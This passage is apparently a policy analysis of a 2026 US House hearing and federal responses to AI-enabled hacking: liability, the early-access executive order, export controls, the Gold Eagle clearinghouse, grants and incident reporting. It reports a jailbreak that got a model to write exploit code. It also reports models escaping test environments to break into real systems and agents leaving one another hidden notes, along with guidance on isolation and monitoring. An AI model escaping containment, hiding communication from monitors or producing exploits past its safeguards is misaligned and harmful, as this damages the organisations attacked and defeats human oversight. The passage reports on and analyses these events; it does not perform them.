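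They would probably start with the city, which chose the system and decided how much it could do without approval. They would have to show that the city was careless, for example by giving staff no way to override the agent. State laws often protect cities from such claims, but many states give less protection when a city runs a business-like service such as water supply.

The city might then try to recover its costs from the company that sold the system. Software contracts often limit the seller's liability to roughly what the customer paid. The resident never signed the contract, so its limits might not apply to the resident's claim that the product was defective. But courts have not settled whether software counts as a product in such claims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed them to go ahead against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, but the ruling was preliminary.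 The restaurant would have a harder time than the resident, because many states do not allow product defect claims for purely financial losses.

Suing a federal agency that had recommended the system would be even harder, because the government keeps its immunity for many decisions that involve policy judgement.

Ramirez was also concerned about communities with little money, but they would have some recourse. Lawyers may take a serious injury case for a share of the damages, and residents with small losses can sometimes sue together. Residents would still need records held by the city or the seller to prove what went wrong with the system. Before any accident, cities could require sellers to keep detailed logs, carry insurance and accept liability for wrongful shutdowns. A small utility may not have the bargaining power to get such terms, which is a reason for states or Congress to set them.

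A city can also reduce the risk by limiting what the agent may do. It could let the agent disconnect an office computer immediately but require a person's approval before it touches the pumps. Requiring approval would conflict with Joyce's call for responses at machine speed, and a small water district may have nobody available overnight to give it.

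## Early government access to new models: the order and its record

A city can limit what an AI agent does on its own network but has no say in when attackers get access to a stronger model. In April, Anthropic alone made that decision for Mythos. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed two days before the hearing, created a way for federal officials to try such models early. Members and witnesses disagreed about whether companies should have to take part. Eight days after the hearing, the administration used a different power, and two of Anthropic's models went offline.

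### What the order sets up

The early-access scheme is in section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days, until August 1, to design a process that works like this:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
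3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get early access, partly to strengthen critical infrastructure.

Developers take part voluntarily. The final clause of Section 3 bars using the section to create a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

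Under the order, the government could get a model up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "trusted partners". Many summaries wrongly describe this as a 30-day review before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on October 1, the government could have it from September 1, but the order does not determine when, or whether, the public would get it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* pointed out that the order does not define "trusted partner" or limit how long the partners' privileged access can last. Everyone else could therefore wait much longer than 30 days.

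The order does not specify what happens if the testers find something alarming. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) noted that a developer could apparently release the model over the government's objections. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, but Trump rejected it because he thought it would hold back innovation.

Because the tests cover only hacking, they could miss a model that hacks poorly but could help someone make a biological weapon, a danger Ogles raised in his opening statement. The scheme also applies only to models a company plans to release, so the company can use others internally without showing them to anyone.

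### Should early access be compulsory?

Magaziner thought the country had been lucky. According to Hendrix's transcript, he asked what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone at once, or had sold it to Putin or the highest bidder. He welcomed the order but said that relying on a voluntary scheme still meant "crossing our fingers" that the next developer would behave as well as Anthropic had.

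His argument is strongest for careless companies. A developer that skips a voluntary test may well have skipped safeguards too, so the scheme could miss the models that most need testing. The argument is weaker for a sale to Russia, because the government already had export controls. Trump also could not have made the tests compulsory just by writing a stricter order. As Just Security explained, he would have needed authority under existing law or a new law from Congress.

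Cable was glad that the scheme was voluntary. He thought wide access would let defenders use new models to find flaws before attackers exploited them. He also thought that holding back American models would achieve little because open-weight models were only a couple of months behind.

But a wide release gives attackers the model on the same day as defenders. That suits an organisation like Mozilla, which can quickly fix its own code, better than a water utility, which has to wait for a supplier's patch. Giving the supplier the model a few weeks early would help the utility, even if a comparable open-weight model came out two months later.

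Ramirez wanted the strictest rule. In *Hearing Statement of Cybersecurity & Infrastructure Protection Subcommittee Ranking Member Delia Ramirez* (Ramirez, 2026), she rejected voluntary pledges and called for companies to prove their systems safe before release. No test can fully prove a general-purpose model safe, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of what users might ask. A law of this kind would have to specify which tests a model must pass and how much remaining risk is acceptable, and she did not suggest either.

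Guariglia was more worried about a "tiered regime" in which companies in good standing with the administration would get the best security tools and others would stay exposed. EFF's written statement opposed limits on releasing models, so he was closer to Cable than to Ramirez on this question.

Joyce said that AI was too important to leave unregulated or to regulate badly, which would be consistent with almost any law. Meserole took no position on whether early access should be compulsory. When Magaziner asked which agency should vet models, Meserole stressed that the work required expertise and praised the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

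The order does not mention CAISI, and it gives Commerce only a consulting role. Days after Trump signed it, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). CAISI could still test models, but outsiders lost one of the few public checks on the companies' own figures.

### The June export controls

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it.

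Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws.

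Anthropic then tested other models on the same flaws. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also identify them, and every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, the shutdown did not keep anyone from the abilities described in Amazon's report. The results also support Cable's point about open-weight models, at least for simple flaws.

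Officials may have feared that someone would find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic itself thought this would probably happen one day. Such a jailbreak could give foreign hackers the abilities of Mythos 5 through Fable 5, which would be a much better reason to act than the flaws Amazon had found.

It is hard to judge which explanation is right because most of the detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look minor. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that Commerce sent the letter. But Anthropic said the letter cited national security without giving specifics.

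Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On June 26, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly 19 days after the shutdown.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic's own list included giving the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, and providing staff and computing power to help the testers. Some of this continued existing work, but much of it resembled what section 3 asks companies to do voluntarily.

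The shutdown partly answers Magaziner, since it showed that the government could restrict a model without the developer's consent. But the government used this power only after release, when customers were already relying on Fable 5. The legal order covered only foreign nationals, so a company that could check nationality might still have been able to sell to every American.

It also shows that compulsory testing alone would not remove uncertainty for developers. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AISI and others on thousands of hours of attempts to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. The government still acted three days after release. A developer could pass a compulsory test and face the same uncertainty unless the law also specified what a pass meant and what new evidence could overturn it.

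### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for this. Chief executive Sam Altman had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. RANE (2026) reported OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

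The administration cleared a broad launch within 12 days, by July 8. The release followed the sequence in section 3, from government to partners to public, although the agencies had not yet finished the framework. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the reports of the clearance specified what officials had checked or how many flaws the partners had fixed in the meantime, so it is hard to say whether the delay made anyone safer.

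The delay did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and happened around the time the administration cleared the model's launch. Even if section 3 were compulsory, it would not cover tests like OpenAI's unless it also applied to models in internal use.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline, according to an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration does not plan to publish the framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that the order does not require publication. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9, the companies involved commented on a draft but could not scan or photograph the final version at a meeting in early August. They therefore have to rely largely on memory.

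Most of what is public comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4 reported these details:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models and does not restrict them after release.
- During the government's review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
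- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what customers will get, but leaves less time to fix serious problems. Excluding open models is harder to justify on security grounds, because a developer cannot recall one after release. The exclusion may matter little for now, since Chinese developers would be very unlikely to submit their models to the NSA anyway. It would matter more if American open-weight models caught up with the best closed ones, as Cable hoped.

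The September article also reported that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report real incidents that a model causes before release. The Hugging Face attack was one such incident.

The White House declined to comment on the secrecy. Keeping the test tasks secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them and avoid being covered. But De Mooy pointed out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly publish the kinds of ability that make a model covered, the time limits and the possible outcomes without revealing the tests.

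Guariglia's warning about tiers has proved fairly accurate. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations had approved access, chosen by unpublished criteria. Nolan (2026) reported critics' concern that the US government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The law firm A&O Shearman urged companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners, according to Just Security.

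There is much less evidence that political favour decided who got access. The Center for American Progress described a hypothetical administration giving a new model to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee before an election. Nothing in the order would prevent that. Publishing the list of partners and the reasons for choosing them would make favouritism easier to detect.

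### Is this licensing in practice?

In an article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Adam Conner called the scheme "voluntary" in name only. He made a similar argument in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), so the two pieces represent one critic. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had already described the order as creating an involuntary approval system.

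Their main argument is that a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will find it hard to refuse a request. The threat does not have to be very likely to work. Suppose that each day of a forced shutdown costs a company five times as much as a day of limited release, because paying customers lose something they already use. Accepting a 12-day limited release would then be cheaper than risking a 19-day shutdown whenever the company put the chance of a shutdown above about 13%:

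12 ÷ (19 × 5) ≈ 0.13

The administration can reply that it has kept to the text of the order. The Center called the June controls a "stark contradiction" of the clause against licensing, but that clause limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves departments' powers under other laws, including the power to control exports. The order's stated policy is to avoid burdensome regulation while responding to the security problems that stronger models create. In keeping with that policy, the government lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a request.

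Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing, so it is also a poor example of a company punished for refusing to take part. Some critics suspected retaliation for something else. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* linked the shutdown to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. The Brennan Center noted that allies of the administration denied this. The later request to OpenAI is some evidence that retaliation was not the whole explanation, since officials also slowed the launch of a company that had signed a contract with the Pentagon.

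"Licensing in practice" fairly describes late June and early July, when two leading developers waited for the government before offering their best models widely. It is harder to tell whether the phrase describes the system since August, because the rules are secret.

A licensing law could give companies more protection, since an applicant would normally know the criteria and could appeal. Even on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic supported a legal power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process was transparent and based on technical facts. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued that the order had created a workable structure but should have made it mandatory.

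De Mooy suggested several ways to make a review fairer. The government would have a fixed period to review a model, after which the company could release it unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Officials would have to give written reasons, and the company could appeal to a different authority. These limits would have helped Anthropic in June whether or not the original testing was compulsory.

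The main objection, from Just Security, is that a compulsory version could protect the large companies that helped design the scheme. OpenAI's support for mandatory evaluations is consistent with that worry, though a company might also want clear rules after this summer's events. Congress could reduce the risk by exempting small developers and consulting people outside the leading companies.

### Bills in Congress and the states

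Ramirez testified that Congress must not undermine state laws until strong federal rules were in place. She cited laws in California and New York that require AI companies to disclose their safeguards and publish reports on safety incidents. Illinois lawmakers had just sent their governor SB 315, which would also require outside audits.

On the same day, two House members from different parties released a draft bill that took nearly the opposite approach to the states. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models.

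Another House bill followed on June 25. It would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act was introduced on July 23. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a separate bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. Its requirements depend on the developer's size and include independent audits, risk management plans and reports of serious incidents, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, so Ramirez could raise the same objection to it.

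Any such law has to define which models it covers. De Mooy reported that the Great American AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. A common estimate of this total is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

By that estimate, a model with 500 billion parameters trained on about 33 trillion tokens would just reach the threshold. A developer can work this out before training starts, but it cannot work out in advance whether a model will qualify under the NSA's secret tests. The number is still only a rough guide to danger, because more efficient training can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a good harness can make a smaller model much more effective. De Mooy sensibly suggested using such a number to decide which models to examine, then testing what they can do.

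Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the administration on October 13. Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that they wanted measurable safety standards and federal test sites, with universities and other independent evaluators also taking part. They wanted the leading role to go to CAISI, which the administration had renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This fits Meserole's emphasis on expertise.

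The senators also asked for security standards for the places where companies train and test models. Such standards would address the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed and that neither section 3 nor the leaked parts of the framework address. Outside testing currently depends heavily on the companies' permission. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress in September that METR investigated the attack at OpenAI's invitation and that nondisclosure agreements limited what its researchers could discuss.

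In November, two House Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks and to disclose their use of AI to carry out research and development autonomously. Violations would carry civil penalties. As described so far, neither this bill nor the FRONTIER Act would make a company wait for government approval before releasing a model, so both fall short of what Ramirez wanted.

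House Democrats promised investigations and new rules at an Oversight Committee hearing on December 2, a month before they were due to take control of the House. According to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026), Maxwell Frost of Florida argued that companies building models capable of cyber break-ins must also secure the systems those models run on. A witness from the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to require that models be tested for dangerous hacking abilities before release.

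Republican Eric Burlison of Missouri replied that a rule might take two or three years, by which time the technology would have changed. That is a serious problem for a law that specifies particular tests, but less so for duties to report incidents or admit independent testers, which would make sense whatever the next models can do.

Burlison also asked where existing laws fell short. One gap is in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which requires intent. In many of the recent cases, no person had told the agents to break into anything, so prosecutors might struggle to charge anyone. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has suggested changing the law to make developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks.

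To pass a law, the new House majority would need the Senate's agreement and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. But its committees can issue subpoenas on their own authority, and a good first one would be for the unpublished framework.

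## Federal help for utilities, hospitals and local governments

The June 2 order asked CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get advanced AI tools. In the first question of the hearing, Ogles pointed out that many small organisations struggle to install patches, list their own equipment and control who can log in. He asked what they would need first, so that new tools would not just produce more alerts. Fong worried about fixing the flaws that AI tools find. He said a company like Corridor could probably turn thousands of findings into patches quickly, but a water district with the same list might have no realistic way to keep up.

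### What the witnesses suggested

Joyce recommended grants that would supply money and know-how. According to Hendrix's transcript, she did not say how large the grants should be or what they should fund. A utility can buy a scanning tool with a grant, but it will still need someone to read the results three years later, when the money may have run out.

Cable said that much of security was "low hanging fruit" and did not need frontier models. His example was network edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access equipment, which connect an organisation to the internet. Foreign hackers have exploited these devices repeatedly. CISA already offers utilities free external scans for such weaknesses. A utility that signed up might learn that anyone on the internet could reach its remote-access program, and could then restrict access without using AI.

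Cable wanted software makers to do more because many of these weaknesses are in their products. If the company behind the remote-access program fixed it properly, every utility that used it would benefit. At CISA, his team had encouraged customers to press for safer products, an approach it called "secure by demand". One water district has little power to influence a software maker, but a state that bought software for all its districts could write security requirements into the contract. Safer products are a good long-term answer for organisations with few technical staff.

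In written testimony, Meserole asked policymakers to strengthen existing warning channels instead of creating new ones. The existing channels include information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), where organisations in one sector share what they know about attacks, and sector coordinating councils, which represent each industry in talks with federal officials. He thought that building on trusted relationships would be faster and that the channels should focus on information people can act on. A hospital with a single IT manager would benefit from fewer, clearer warnings.

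Some of these channels had already lost federal support. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the advisory council that let sector councils meet officials in private. That September CISA stopped funding the ISAC for state and local governments, and the ISAC then began charging for membership. Following Meserole's advice would therefore mean repairing some existing channels first.

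### Section 2 of the executive order

The White House order assigned these tasks for civilian systems:

- CISA had 30 days, until July 2, to issue binding directives and other guidance. These had to speed up the defence of federal civilian systems, expand programmes that improve AI-enabled defensive tools, and help agencies, state and local authorities and infrastructure operators get such tools.
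- The Treasury had the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. It would coordinate searches for vulnerabilities, check the findings, and help to prioritise and distribute patches.
- The White House budget office had 30 days to find out whether existing grant programmes had money for applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection".
- The federal personnel office had 60 days to expand the routes by which cybersecurity specialists could join the government.

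The tools for small operators could include covered frontier models "where appropriate", which links this part of the order to the secret testing framework. But a rural hospital that cannot install the patches it already has may benefit little from such a model.

CISA's binding directives apply only to federal civilian agencies, so it can offer a water district advice and services but cannot use a directive to make the district install a patch. The order also depends on money Congress has already provided. The grants review would be more useful to a university or security company developing a scanner than to a water district that needs staff.

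### CISA or the Treasury?

In a statement for the hearing, Bennie Thompson objected to the choice of the Treasury to run the clearinghouse, arguing that the job fell "squarely under CISA's responsibilities" and that the Treasury lacked the expertise. He said CISA had lost more than 1,000 people since early 2025. The agency had about 3,300 staff when Trump took office, so that is nearly a third. Even so, he thought CISA was the only part of the federal government with the knowledge and relationships to lead.

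Several former officials had made similar complaints shortly before the order. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that CISA would normally help explain the changing threat to policymakers but lacked "the bench strength". Before Mythos, Ma and Montgomery's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) had already listed restoring CISA's workforce and funding among its top five recommendations to the administration and Congress.

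The administration publicly justified the Treasury's role mainly by pointing to banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department was working with companies to protect financial institutions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, so the Treasury already had close relationships with some of the organisations that knew the model best. This is a reasonable argument for starting with finance, but a much weaker one for relying on the Treasury in water and healthcare, where it has no comparable role.

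The White House made its case for the cuts in its May 2025 budget proposal. It asked Congress to cut $491 million from CISA and return the agency to defending federal networks and critical infrastructure. It also accused CISA of censorship because of the agency's earlier work on misinformation. Some Republicans in Congress agreed, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) noted that Senator Rand Paul had said he would like to eliminate the agency.

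This could justify closing the misinformation work, but it does not explain losses as large as those Thompson described. Protecting critical infrastructure was supposed to be CISA's core mission, and the June order gave the agency more of that work. Many staff also chose to accept offers to resign, which made it harder for managers to keep the skills they needed most.

### What CISA issued

On June 10, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them put off lower-risk ones. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies must fix the worst within three days and have 180 days to start meeting the new deadlines. That period ends on December 7.

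Claude's severity ratings often run higher than maintainers' own, which is one reason to rank flaws by risk. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reported that Acting CISA Director Nick Andersen made a similar argument at the Black Hat conference in August, calling for "ruthless prioritization".

Utilities and hospitals can copy the directive's approach, but they don't have to. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) explains that the directive doesn't even apply to federal contractors, although agencies must check that their contracts allow them to comply. A three-day deadline would be unrealistic for a water utility that tests each update on spare equipment before installing it on the systems that run its pumps. Such a utility might do better to cut off outside access to a vulnerable program immediately and patch it later.

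Access to AI tools also began with the federal government. In June, Andersen said CISA would give its federal partners access to specific AI platforms by the end of that week, according to IANS Research's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026). His announcement did not answer Ogles's question about small operators. They would also need help acting on what the tools found.

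### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The administration announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14. That was 12 days after the order's deadline, but The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that it was already operating. The Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA.

Companies choose whether to take part. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that developers of open-source models were included, but he did not name them, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* reported that Anthropic had agreed in June to join.

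A researcher who used AI to find the buffer overflow in the utility's remote-access program could report it through VINCE, an existing system that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs. Gold Eagle's software would check whether the flaw was real and whether someone had already reported it, then rank it by urgency. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center could then contact the program's maker. Once there was a patch, the clearinghouse could tell utilities how urgently they needed to install it and what to do if they could not.

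That last step could help small operators most. Cybersecurity Dive interviewed experts a month after the launch and found the most support for using the clearinghouse to draw attention to important patches. The government knows which industries foreign hackers and criminals are targeting, so it can tell a water district which two of 50 updates to install this week. It could also publicise patches that users have written for software versions the maker no longer supports.

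The experts were more doubtful about the rest:

- Coordinating searches works only for those who take part. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, thought it more realistic to coordinate the government's own scanning.
- Companies have become better at separating real flaws from false alarms, so there may be less need for the government to check findings.
- Most researchers will still report flaws directly to the software maker, so the clearinghouse will see only a small fraction of them.
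- A central store of unpatched flaws would be very attractive to hackers.
- The software industry had already started three coordination projects of its own, called Lightwell, Akrites and Athena.

Moussouris also warned that the CERT Coordination Center did not have enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Anthropic sent maintainers 3,491 reports between May 22 and November 2, or about 30 each working day. If a report took an analyst one day, the centre would need about 30 analysts for Anthropic's reports alone. Automation could reduce that number considerably, but Gold Eagle would also receive reports from others.

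Some of these critics have interests of their own. Alex Stamos, who said there was "no need for the government to step in", is chief security officer at Corridor, the company Cable co-founded. Dan Lorenc, who questioned the need to validate findings, runs Chainguard, which created Athena. Their objections about scale are still convincing because a voluntary system cannot process flaws that no one reports to it.

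Companies may also hesitate to take part because the order gives the NSA an advisory role in forming the clearinghouse and does not stop the agency from using reported flaws for spying. A public rule against such use would address part of Guariglia's concern about hoarding and might encourage more companies to join.

Faster warnings will not always help. Mandiant said in March that patches came an average of seven days after exploits. When an attack comes before the patch, a utility has to limit the damage another way, such as by keeping the pump controls on a separate network.

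By mid-August, no published results could show whether Gold Eagle had sped up repairs. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline immediately, because without one nobody could later tell whether the clearinghouse had helped.

### The White House task force and the October guidance

On October 4 Trump announced another coordinating body, the "Super Intelligence Force", which will manage the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project.

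The new White House task force could duplicate CISA's work with infrastructure operators, which is one of the agency's main jobs. The task force can settle disputes between departments more easily than CISA can, but it would be a poor substitute for an agency whose staff can visit a water plant. Small operators also now have one more federal body to keep track of.

CISA was still involved in other AI work. On October 16 it published guidance with the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre on isolating models during tests. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) described it as the government's most detailed advice on the subject. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all said that models escaped from test environments over the summer and broke into real organisations' systems or websites.

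Much of the agencies' advice matches what went wrong in the Hugging Face attack. They advise developers to look for hidden ways agents could leave one another notes, use outside monitoring tools, and write policies for when to shut down a test. They also recommend that senior executives take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, and that companies bring in independent auditors and not rely only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. METR's president told Congress that relying almost entirely on AI monitors had become normal practice because the tests produce more data than people can read.

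The guidance is voluntary, so a company can still run a large test without isolating it properly. Utilities and hospitals would benefit only indirectly, because an escaped agent would be less likely to attack them.

### State and local grants

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program is the closest existing match to Joyce's proposal. It provided $1 billion over four years, according to the National Association of Counties' *Support Continuing Appropriations State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program*. Split equally among the country's local governments, of which there are about 90,000 including school and water districts, that would be less than $2,800 a year each.

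That would not pay for a security specialist, but 50 water districts that pooled their shares would have almost $140,000 a year, enough to employ one. Shared staff would suit small operators better than 50 separate software purchases. The programme is for governments, so a private rural hospital would normally need to find help elsewhere.

Cable urged Congress to pass the PILLAR Act, which would extend the programme into the 2030s. The bill would clarify that grants can cover industrial control equipment, such as the computers that run pumps, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 5078 Passed in House* (2025). It would also require CISA to do more to tell rural communities about its free services, as Western Water's *Cybersecurity grants for states and tribes move through Congress* (2025) reported. That outreach could help a small district more than access to a frontier model would.

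The House passed the bill by voice vote on November 17, 2025, and it went to the Senate homeland security committee, which Rand Paul chairs. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. The bill includes no funding, so if it became law, Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

A rival Senate bill, the *State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program Reauthorization Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would authorise grants only for fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30. Congress had extended the existing programme to the same date, according to Morris's *Congress Extends Expired Cyber Laws in New Government Spending Deal*. A September funding bill extended several programmes again, but Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) does not list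 the grants among them, so the grant programme's legal authority may have lapsed.

### Information sharing and incident reports

Gold Eagle and the ISACs both rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law protects companies from lawsuits and regulatory penalties when they voluntarily give threat information to the government. It also lets competitors share this information with each other without breaking antitrust law. If the maker of the remote-access program found intruders in its own network, for example, its lawyers would have less reason to delay a warning to CISA.

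The cyber threat-sharing law lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods. The September funding bill extended it to December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035 in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

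Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Paul has held up a long renewal because he wants it to include a provision on speech. Another objection is that shared data can include personal information about the victims of an attack, which is why EFF opposed the original law. Congress could limit what CISA does about online speech and tighten the privacy rules without removing companies' legal protection.

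Industry groups warn that companies would share less if the law lapsed. One way to test this is to compare the number of reports CISA received before, during and after the six-week lapse in 2025.

Ramirez asked how Congress could make good decisions about AI when most attacks on critical infrastructure go unreported. A 2022 law required CISA to write a rule making such reports mandatory. The 2024 draft would require operators to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and was still working on the final rule when Ramirez spoke. Officials had earlier outlined changes to the rule, according to ExecutiveGov's *White House, CISA Preview Cyber Strategy, CIRCIA Update & AI Security Initiatives*.

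Even a finished rule would leave gaps, because the draft covered only water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, which excludes most small ones. A lower limit would give CISA more complete information but add work for the operators with the least time. A short form for those operators could be a reasonable compromise. It could also include a question about signs of AI use, which would start to provide the representative figures that Joyce's examples could not.

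### Measuring protection on the ground

The official announcements show that CISA met its deadline for a federal directive and that the Treasury set up a clearinghouse. They are poor evidence about whether a particular hospital or utility is safer, because several things still have to happen after the federal government acts.

Suppose 1,000 small utilities use the remote-access program and Gold Eagle sends a warning about it. If 60% read the warning, half of those know they have the program, and half of that group install the patch within a month, 150 utilities are protected. If every utility kept a complete list of its software, 300 would be protected. Finding the flaw a week earlier would not change either figure, although it would give the utilities more time.

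The percentages are invented, but they show why Ogles was right to ask about basic practices first. They are also a reason for CISA to publish data such as the number of small operators that use its services and how long they take to fix exposed systems. CISA could get some of this from its free scans by checking whether a weakness is still visible a month after a warning. The results would probably look better than those for utilities nationwide, because utilities that sign up for scans are likely to be more careful.

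### The December 10 hearing

The subcommittee will hold another hearing on December 10, 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists the topics as frontier AI, risks to encryption and the country's readiness for a major incident. The witnesses are Rob Lee of Dragos, which protects industrial control systems; Stacy O'Mara of the security company Armadin; Tatyana Bolton of the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition; and Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the AI industry.

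Lee and Bolton should be able to say more about pumps and power stations than the June witnesses could. But nobody on the list runs a utility or hospital or represents CISA, although Thompson had asked in June to hear from its officials soon. The information-sharing law will expire the next day unless Congress acts first.
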